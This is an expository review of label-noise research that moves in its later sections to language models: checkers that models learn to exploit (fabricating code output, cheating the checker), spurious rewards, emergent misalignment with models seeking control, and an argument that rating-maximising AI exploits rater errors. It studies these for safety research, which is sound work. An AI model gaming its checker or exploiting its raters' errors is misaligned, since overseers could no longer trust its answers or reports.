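Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether a teacher network trained with label smoothing produces good students. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) compared two teachers on MNIST with correct labels. The teacher trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. The teacher trained with smoothing did slightly better, at 0.59%, but its student did worse, at 0.91%.

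Müller and colleagues argue that smoothing erases information about how much an image resembles other classes. A teacher trained on hard labels may assign a higher probability of "7" to a sloppy 1 than to a neat one, and the student learns from the difference. Smoothing gives both images a target of 0.01 for "7". When Müller and colleagues plotted the internal representations of a teacher trained with smoothing, the images of each class lay in a tight cluster, about equally far from all the other classes. A student learns little from such a teacher beyond the class labels.

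Lukasik and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20% noise, and this time the smoothed teachers produced better students. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 64.5% with 32-layer networks and from 64.3% to 65.6% with 56-layer networks. The reported gains on CIFAR-10 were much larger, from 80.4% to 87.0% with 32 layers and from 78.0% to 87.1% with 56. But the two lower CIFAR-10 figures are identical to the paper's figures for networks trained without a teacher, so the CIFAR-100 results are probably more reliable.

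The two findings are compatible because the effect of smoothing a teacher depends on whether its training labels are correct. With correct labels, smoothing removes useful detail from the teacher's probabilities. When labels are noisy, an unsmoothed teacher also memorises errors, which its student then learns. Smoothing removes some of these errors along with some of the detail, and in these tests the benefit of removing errors outweighed the loss of detail. Müller and colleagues anticipated this in a remark on translation, where the teacher's answers contain errors even on its training data. They wrote that it was unclear which kind of teacher would be better.

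Researchers disagree about whether label smoothing harms distillation on clean data. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* reports that students whose teachers were trained with label smoothing did at least as well as other students, and that the teacher's accuracy mattered most.

A teacher network trained on smoothed targets can remove scattered labelling errors, but not errors it has learned as a general rule. If it has learned that 1s with a long upstroke are 7s, it labels every such image "7" for the student.

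### Losses that tolerate noise

Instead of changing the targets, one can choose a loss function that wrong labels affect less. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a simple condition for this. For any output of the network, the losses for all possible labels must add up to the same constant C:

Σₖ L(k) = C

Suppose each label is wrong with probability δ and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. If c is the correct class, the average loss is

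(1 − δ)·L(c) + [δ/(K − 1)]·[C − L(c)] = constant + [1 − δK/(K − 1)]·L(c)

As long as δ is below (K − 1)/K, which is the crossover for uniform noise, the factor in front of L(c) is positive, so the network with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones.

The absolute error Σₖ |pₖ − yₖ| meets the condition. It equals 2(1 − p_y) for a recorded label y, which sums to 2K − 2 over all K labels, or 18 for ten digits. Cross-entropy doesn't meet the condition, because its sum over the ten labels is 23.0 when the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, but 41.5 when it gives one digit 0.91 and the others 0.01. Cross-entropy therefore penalises confident answers when labels are wrong at random.

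Uniform label noise wouldn't by itself reduce top-1 accuracy, since the correct class stays in first place under cross-entropy as well as absolute error. In practice, the two losses differ in how strongly each label raises the score of its class. If the network gives the labelled class probability p_y, the strength is 1 − p_y with cross-entropy and 2p_y(1 − p_y) with absolute error. For example, if a 1 is mislabelled 7 and the network gives 7 a probability of only 1%, the strengths are 0.99 and 0.02. With absolute error, labels that the network rates as very unlikely therefore have little effect on training, so it memorises fewer of them.

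Learning is slower for the same reason. At the start of training on 100 classes, the network gives each class a probability of about 1%, so even correct labels are implausible. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) reports that a network trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels reached only 16.7% accuracy with absolute error, compared with 77.3% with cross-entropy.

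Lemire Paquin and colleagues show how to turn any loss into one that meets the condition, by subtracting its average over all classes:

L′(y) = L(y) − (1/K)·Σₖ L(k)

The new losses always add up to zero. For cross-entropy, −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z are the scores. The second term is the same for every label, so it cancels, leaving −z_y plus the average score, which is called the unhinged loss. Negative smoothing approaches the same loss, apart from a constant factor, as its weight goes to minus infinity. With ten classes, the unhinged loss always pushes the recorded class's score up with a strength of 0.9, however confident the network already is. Correctly labelled images therefore keep counteracting the wrong labels even after the network has learned those images. The scores could grow without limit under this loss, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues rescale them to a fixed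 length.

The α-MAE loss combines the unhinged loss with absolute error. The table compares the losses under uniform noise and under uneven noise, in which some labelling mistakes are more common than others.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | CIFAR-10, 40% uneven | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | CIFAR-100, 40% uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 51.9% | 75.4% | 77.3% | 29.0% | 45.5% |
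| Absolute error | 77.3% | 58.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Unhinged | 76.6% | 76.6% | 74.7% | 44.5% | 42.6% |
| α-MAE | 81.8% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 56.4% | 42.0% |

The new losses were far better than cross-entropy under uniform noise, and they learned CIFAR-100 from clean labels almost as well as cross-entropy did. Under uneven noise, the new losses had little or no advantage when Lemire Paquin and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually. When they kept the rate constant for most of the training, α-MAE reached 65.0% in the last column and cross-entropy reached 49.1%.

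For noise that differs between classes, Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee requires that the correct label be the most common one in every class and that some network could have zero loss on clean labels. When a wrong label is more common, absolute error can do more damage than cross-entropy, because it drives the predicted probability of the correct class to zero, so lowering the decision threshold cannot recover that class.

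*L_DMI* (2019) proposes a loss with a guarantee that holds for any amount and pattern of label noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the individual input, so it doesn't cover errors concentrated on one kind of 1. The earlier identifiability argument also still applies, and the labels alone can't show which group of images is the 1s and which is the 7s.

### Using what the network learns first

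Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so the simplest defence is to stop training in between. A held-out set with noisy labels can show when to stop if it has the same uniform noise as the training set. A network with true accuracy a then agrees with a share (1 − δ)·a + δ(1 − a)/(K − 1) of the held-out labels, where δ is the share of wrong labels and K is the number of classes. In the MNIST experiment by Baygorrea and Gomes with 40% noise, this share would have fallen from 58% when true accuracy was highest to 41% at the end of training. Noisy held-out labels are misleading if the errors are concentrated. For example, if every 1 with a long upstroke is labelled 7 in both sets, a network that learns this error scores higher on the held-out set.

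Stopping early also ends the learning of rare but correct examples. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* therefore lets training continue but adds a term that holds the network to its earlier predictions. For each image, the loss is

−log p_y + λ·log(1 − Σₖ pₖtₖ)

where t is a set of probabilities computed from the network's own past outputs and λ sets the strength of the term. The added term falls as p and t agree more closely on one class.

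If an image of a 1 is mislabelled 7, and the network's current and past outputs are both 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7", the label pushes the score of "1" down with a strength of 0.8. With λ = 3, the added term pushes it up with a strength of 0.9, which slightly outweighs the label's effect. The term also keeps correct labels influential. Once the network gives "1" a probability of 0.99 for a correctly labelled image, cross-entropy pushes the score of "1" up with a strength of only 0.01, but the added term brings the total to about 1.5.

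In a comparison by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform label noise, this method reached 88.9% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for negative smoothing, 75.0% for label smoothing and 74.0% for ordinary training.

The method preserves whatever the network learned first. The paper proves that even a linear classifier learns the correct classes before it memorises the wrong labels, but the proof assumes random errors that leave the correct label in the majority. If the network learns early that 1s with long upstrokes are 7s, the added term preserves that mistake and would also weaken the effect of the few correct labels on such images.

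### Dropping or relabelling suspicious examples

Examples with wrong labels also have a larger loss while the network still follows the general pattern. Many methods therefore train only on examples with a small loss. In Co-teaching, each of two networks chooses the small-loss examples that the other learns from.

*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in this approach. Early versions drop a fixed share of every batch, which requires knowing the noise rate and assuming it is the same in each batch. At a noise rate of 20%, a batch of 128 images has about 26 wrong labels on average, but the number often varies between 17 and 34. A high loss can also come from an unusual image with a correct label, or from an image that belongs to none of the classes.

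Sun and colleagues' own method also compares each image with its nearest neighbours. It treats an image as belonging to no class if the network's predictions for two altered copies of it differ strongly.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* notes another drawback of choosing easy examples. The network already fits them, so they change its weights very little.

Selecting training examples by their loss can remove the correctly labelled ones when errors are concentrated in one kind of example. Suppose annotators label 90% of the 1s with a long upstroke as 7s, and the network learns this pattern. The mislabelled 1s then have a small loss and stay in the training set, while the correctly labelled 10% have a large loss and are removed.

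Relabelling keeps suspicious examples but replaces their labels, wholly or partly, with the network's own predictions. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, warn that a network trained on wrong labels may predict those same labels. In CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human errors in 40% of its labels, they examined the examples whose labels looked most trustworthy based on their loss. The proposed replacements matched the recorded labels in 99.7% of these examples but were correct in only 74.7%.

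Many relabelling methods use a single score to weight both the recorded label and the network's prediction, so lowering the label's weight raises the prediction's. Fan and Li's method, TRACE, scores the two separately. If the label's score is 0.2 and the prediction's is 0.3, the usual rule gives the prediction a weight of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while TRACE gives it (1 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.24 and reduces the influence of the whole example. But TRACE scores predictions by the network's confidence, so it doesn't filter out annotators' errors that the network confidently repeats.

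Errors that favour one class can be hard for these methods even below the crossover. In results that Fan and Li collected for CIFAR-100, DivideMix, a selection and relabelling method, reached 74.2% accuracy with half of the labels wrong at random, but only 52.3% with 40% of the labels changed to one particular other class. Another method, RoLR, did slightly better on the second kind of noise, so not all methods have this weakness.

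### Results on human labels

The table shows accuracy on the noisiest set of CIFAR-10N and on CIFAR-100N, both with about 40% of their labels wrong. The results for smoothing come from Wei and colleagues, those for α-MAE from Lemire Paquin and colleagues, and the rest from Fan and Li. For ordinary training, the table also includes results from Wei and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | CIFAR-100N |
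| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 67.7% or 77.7% | 47.8% or 55.5% |
| Co-teaching | 62.3% | 40.5% |
| Label smoothing, best weight | 82.8% | 55.8% |
| Negative smoothing, best weight | 83.0% | 58.6% |
| α-MAE (2026) | 81.3% | 59.4% |
| DivideMix | 89.2% | 55.2% |
| ANNE (2025) | 93.0% | 66.0% |
| ANNE with TRACE (2026) | 93.5% | 66.6% |

The two figures for ordinary training on CIFAR-10N differ by ten points, so small differences between rows from different papers mean little. Positive and negative smoothing perform almost equally well on CIFAR-10N, although 40% of the labels are wrong. Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training in the same comparison, which suggests that choosing small-loss examples is not enough on its own.

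The best recent methods combine selection, relabelling and other techniques, and recover most of the accuracy lost to the errors in CIFAR-10N. This fits the estimate by Zhu and colleagues, which suggests that most of those errors are scattered. Their linear classifier on DINOv2 features was even more accurate with the same labels and none of these techniques, but it benefited from features learned from a large collection of other images, and it had far fewer weights to memorise errors with.

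## Language models trained on wrong answers or wrong rewards

The linear classifier on DINOv2 features worked well despite wrong labels partly because most of the learning happened before the wrong labels were introduced. Language models also learn in stages. Developers first train them to predict a huge amount of text (pretraining), then adjust them with a much smaller set of example answers (fine-tuning). Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a checker rewards the good ones. Errors can enter at any stage, for example from web pages, careless annotators, weaker models or faulty checkers.

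Pretraining doesn't change which output gives the lowest fine-tuning loss. If 10% of the fine-tuning labels for the capital of Australia are "Sydney" and the rest are "Canberra", the loss is lowest when the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.1 and "Canberra" 0.9, even if the pretrained model was almost certain of "Canberra".

But fine-tuning is usually short and includes each question only a few times, so the model stays closer to its starting point. What it learns depends mostly on what the wrong labels have in common, because the parts of the updates they share add up. Unrelated wrong answers may have little effect on other questions, but the model may learn a general habit if the wrong answers all follow the same rule or give the same kind of bad advice.

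### Random and consistent errors in training text

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, which includes the test with several false rules described earlier, also compares random errors with a single consistent false rule. Half of the solutions are again false. The models learn from scratch, so they have no earlier knowledge to counteract the errors. The table shows the results for a model with 86 million weights.

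| | Random errors | One consistent rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solution's share of the probability, compared with all possible false ones | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Test problems solved | 52.8% | 35.5% |

A model that reproduced the mix of solutions would score 50% in the first row. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* therefore finds a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but no preference for them over solutions that follow a consistent false rule. Models with up to 3 billion weights gave similar results. Part of the difference in the second row arises because random errors split the remaining probability among many false solutions, so the correct one ranks first more often.

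The gap persisted when false solutions were in the majority. When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the model preferred them in 72% of cases when they made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of cases when they made up 80%. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, more than its 20% frequency.

### When a checker accepts wrong answers

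In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

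Checkers make two kinds of error. They reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on the difference between them:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

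Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, and the checker accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J = 0.4. The table shows what happens to 100 answers.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number written | 10 | 90 |
| Number rewarded | 7 | 27 |
| Average advantage | +0.76 | −0.08 |

The model improves even though almost four in five of the answers the checker rewards are wrong. Correct answers make up 21% of the rewarded answers but 10% of all the answers the model writes, so training makes them more common.

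If the two rates are swapped, the checker accepts 30% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. The advantages become −0.76 for correct answers and +0.08 for wrong ones, and the model gets worse. Learning therefore reverses when a wrong answer is more likely to be accepted than a correct one, not when wrong answers receive more total reward.

If p is the probability of a wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive that in the simplest case it changes at the rate

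−η·(J/σ)·p²·(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign determines the direction. Progress is slow when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a model that never writes a correct answer can't learn to. If the checker makes both errors at the same rate δ, J is 1 − 2δ, the same quantity whose square gave the value of a noisy label with two classes.

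To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the checker's verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
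| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and lost nearly all its ability when J was −0.1. In theory, every positive J leads to the same final accuracy, at different speeds, but these runs were too short to confirm that. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which makes the final accuracy depend on J as well.

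Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors and find that some models tolerate random ones better than others. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

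### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

J fully describes a checker only if the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Real checkers also make errors that depend on how an answer is written, and a model can learn to write the kind of answers that the checker wrongly accepts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built several such errors into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the two models they trained, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, improved from about 20% to about 90%.

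| Checker's error | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random errors | Rises more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Accepts numbers close to the correct one | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
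| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

The models adapted to the wrongful rejections. For instance, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected English. Wrongful acceptances did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

The two words had different effects because they belong to different ways of answering. With "Certainly", the model added the word at the start and still did the calculation mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote code it could not run, then made up the output.

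This collapse can't be predicted from J. The "python" checker still accepts every correct answer, so its true-positive rate is always 100% and J never falls below zero. At the start, few wrong answers contain the word "python" and J is close to 1. As the model uses the word more often, the false-positive rate rises and J approaches zero, where the theory for random errors predicts no change. But by then training has already reinforced a way of answering that usually gives the wrong result.

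A checker that makes fewer errors can produce a less accurate model. When the checker accepted numbers slightly above or below the correct one, the models' accuracy levelled off. A checker that accepted only those on one side made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors push the model towards answers that are consistently too high or too low.

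These tests don't compare random and systematic errors at equal rates, because the rate of a systematic error changes as the model learns. The false-positive rate of the checker that accepted nearby numbers reached almost 100% within about 50 steps.

Checkers used in practice have both kinds of weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is therefore about 0.90 for the first checker and 0.50 for the second, both far above zero. But in another study, a language-model checker tended to accept answers that began with a stock phrase, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of that model's outputs had become "Thought Process:".

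Corrections developed for noisy labels also work for some reward errors. In one test that Gupta and Joshi describe, a version of forward correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. It failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Researchers have not yet tested the correction against errors that a model can exploit.

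Egashira and colleagues found that occasionally using an accurate checker also helps. Using one at every tenth step was mostly enough to keep accuracy from levelling off. Preventing the collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model usually kept the behaviour that the faulty checker rewarded.

### Improvement from random and incorrect rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five rewards. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

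| Answers that received a reward | Gain after 300 steps (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards have a J of zero, so according to the theory they should have had no effect. The reward for wrong answers has a negative J, because it never goes to a correct answer, so it should have made the model worse.

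The gains depended on the model family. Other Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, including the incorrect one, while Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse unless the reward was informative. This matters for the field because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

Shao and colleagues suggest that training brought out a useful skill Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. Before this training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Without this training, making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to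 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of a Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when rewarded only for using the word "python", but Egashira and colleagues' models collapsed when the checker accepted any answer containing that word. The same faulty reward can therefore help or harm a model, depending on how good it already is at the behaviour the reward reinforces.

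This still doesn't explain why random rewards should favour code, since on average they push each word's probability up as often as down. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can change a probability. Once a word's probability has moved by more than, say, 20%, only pushes back towards its starting value have any effect. A word with a probability of 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6. A word at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so clipping never brings its probability back down, but can still push it up after a fall. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does with high probability. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the consistent improvement disappeared, though some runs still improved by chance.

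Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, and they report gains for Llama models and QwQ. In their account, a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce few of them and do little harm.

Another explanation is that the test problems were already in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

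Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have seen. Only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results, and reversed rewards made accuracy collapse quickly. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

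Memorised tests can't be the full explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated problems and still found improvements from random rewards. They compared two saved versions of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to more selective data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards.

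| Source of the stored answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the quality of the answers can't explain the whole difference. Results varied widely between runs, and the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, far above the average. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but not if they removed it. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the model must have acquired the necessary skill in earlier training.

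Rewards for wrong answers carry misleading information, so they need a further explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the correct ones, so the reward often went to mostly sound reasoning. A study by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang supports this. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang replaced the whole answer key with a model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five tests was 9.8 points lower. According to Egashira and colleagues, a random answer key led to complete collapse. Errors that resemble the model's own mistakes can therefore do less harm than random ones in reinforcement learning, which is the opposite of the result for training text.

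### Narrow fine-tuning with wide effects

Fine-tuning on one kind of bad answer can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues showed that training on insecure code can cause it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists later studies that produced it with incorrect advice in many fields, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and with examples that look innocent individually. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

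In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model Llama-3.3 on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal state in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. This raised the honesty score to between 75% and 79%, higher than before the fine-tuning, and roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of what the original had learned about honesty. Similarly, some networks still compute the correct answer after memorising a wrong one.

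Researchers disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. One plausible reason is that the examples share a general quality, such as carelessness about harm, which the model learns faster than the details that differ between them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found that fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated test questions. They could also predict how well the model would behave on particular questions after fine-tuning from its activity beforehand, so existing knowledge appears to shape how the learned behaviour spreads.

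*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The Llama result shows that a smaller model can also be affected when trained on other data. In most cases in the 2026 study, the models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Image classifiers similarly learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, but memorising those labels causes isolated errors rather than a broad change in behaviour.

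Even rare bad examples can do harm if later training rewards the same behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples showed a model cheating its checker. Two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real accuracy collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their accuracy only stopped rising. The samples are too small to show that the examples made cheating more likely, but the examples may have made it more damaging. A 1.2% error rate would barely affect the most likely answer in ordinary training on labels, but reinforcement learning makes a rare behaviour more common with every update if it earns high rewards.

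## Predictable supervisor errors and the argument about human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some of the mistakes people make in these comparisons are slips, but others follow a pattern, for example if most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

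Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, considers errors that follow a pattern potentially fatal. In a 2022 list of obstacles to making AI safe, he wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". His argument has four steps:

- Raters make errors that follow patterns.
- The best predictor of their ratings also predicts these errors.
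- A system that maximises ratings therefore favours the cases in which raters wrongly approve.
- If a system learns and maximises the ratings perfectly, the result kills the people who gave them.

As proved earlier, cross-entropy is lowest when a network reproduces the noisy label distribution, errors included, so the claim about the best predictor holds with unlimited data. Real networks train on limited data and may stop well before they reproduce that distribution. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether they learn the raters' errors in practice, and how much harm those errors cause if they do.

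### The reply from label noise

Zack M. Davis's 2024 dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir argues that raters will make mistakes, and that training will favour a system that models the raters over one that wants what they want. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with the experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, in which a network still classified digits well with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased ratings should lead to death rather than a small loss of performance. The dialogue ends before Doomimir presents his evidence, and readers continued the argument in the comments.

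One commenter objected that Rolnick and colleagues never let a wrong label become more common than the correct one. When the two were equally common, accuracy had already fallen from nearly 90% to about 50%. If most raters prefer the wrong answer on some kind of question, that answer is the most common label, and a network should learn to give it.

Another commenter replied that mislabelling many, but not most, 1s as 7s is also an easy error to describe. If networks readily learned such errors, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the errors became more common, but it hardly changed until the crossover.

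The first commenter answered that top-1 prediction doesn't show all that the network has learned, because a network that has learned the annotators' error rate exactly still outputs "1" every time. Steady accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the network did not learn the errors. This doesn't explain why accuracy fell somewhat even before the crossover, but limited data can account for that.

Other experiments support the objection. Accuracy fell almost to zero when Zhu and colleagues raised the noise past the crossover, and Drory and colleagues' networks learned errors that were concentrated on one kind of image. Tolerance of label noise therefore does not protect against a mistake that most raters make about the same kind of answer.

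None of this shows how often most raters are wrong about the same kind of answer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for 4% or less of the photographs in CIFAR-10N. The share may be much higher for long programs or legal arguments, which are harder to judge than photographs. When raters compare two answers, there is only one wrong choice, so errors can't spread over many wrong classes and the crossover comes at an error rate of 50%.

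### A weak model supervising a strong one

In most label-noise experiments, researchers insert the errors themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied errors that arise because the supervisor is less capable than the model it trains. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since they couldn't test that directly, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

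Each experiment had three steps. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels, which shows how well it can do the task. The result is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

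A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1. In one test on ImageNet, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network with 56.6% accuracy. The student was a linear classifier on features from DINO, a network trained on images without labels. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of the possible 18.3 points, a score of about 0.42.

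The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation differed by a factor of up to ten million. Burns and colleagues tested them on 22 two-choice language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
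| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models are close in size | Recovers less |
| Human preferences | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little change |

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. But the result was weakest for human preferences, the task closest to Yudkowsky's concern. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly for models more capable than people.

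EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. The student consistently outperformed its supervisor across 21 language datasets, so the basic finding doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. Most of EleutherAI's changes to the method did not help.

The students succeeded partly because they already contained a lot of knowledge about the tasks. Burns and colleagues suggest that a weak supervisor needs only to bring out this knowledge. They tested this by fitting a linear classifier, with correct labels, to a large model's internal activity. The classifier's average accuracy was 72% on the original model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract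 from the model's internal activity, though fitting the classifier required correct labels.

Weak supervision can also make a model worse. In some of the chess tests, students fine-tuned on labels from very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning.

### How many errors the students copied

A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably higher agreement, so the students had copied some errors.

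A commenter on Davis's dialogue tried to estimate how many. They took rough numbers for the language tasks from Burns and colleagues' charts. The supervisor was right about 60% of the time. When it was right, the student agreed with it about 90% of the time. When it was wrong, agreement depended heavily on the student's size, and the commenter chose a middle value of 70%. Each question has only two possible answers, and a student that agrees with a wrong supervisor is also wrong.

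| Supervisor's answer | Share of questions | Student is wrong in | Student's errors, as a share of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 60% | 10% of these | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% of these | 28% |
| All questions | 100% | | 34% |

The commenter attributed the 28 points to copying and the other 6 to the student's own limits. If so, copied errors were already the main thing holding the student back.

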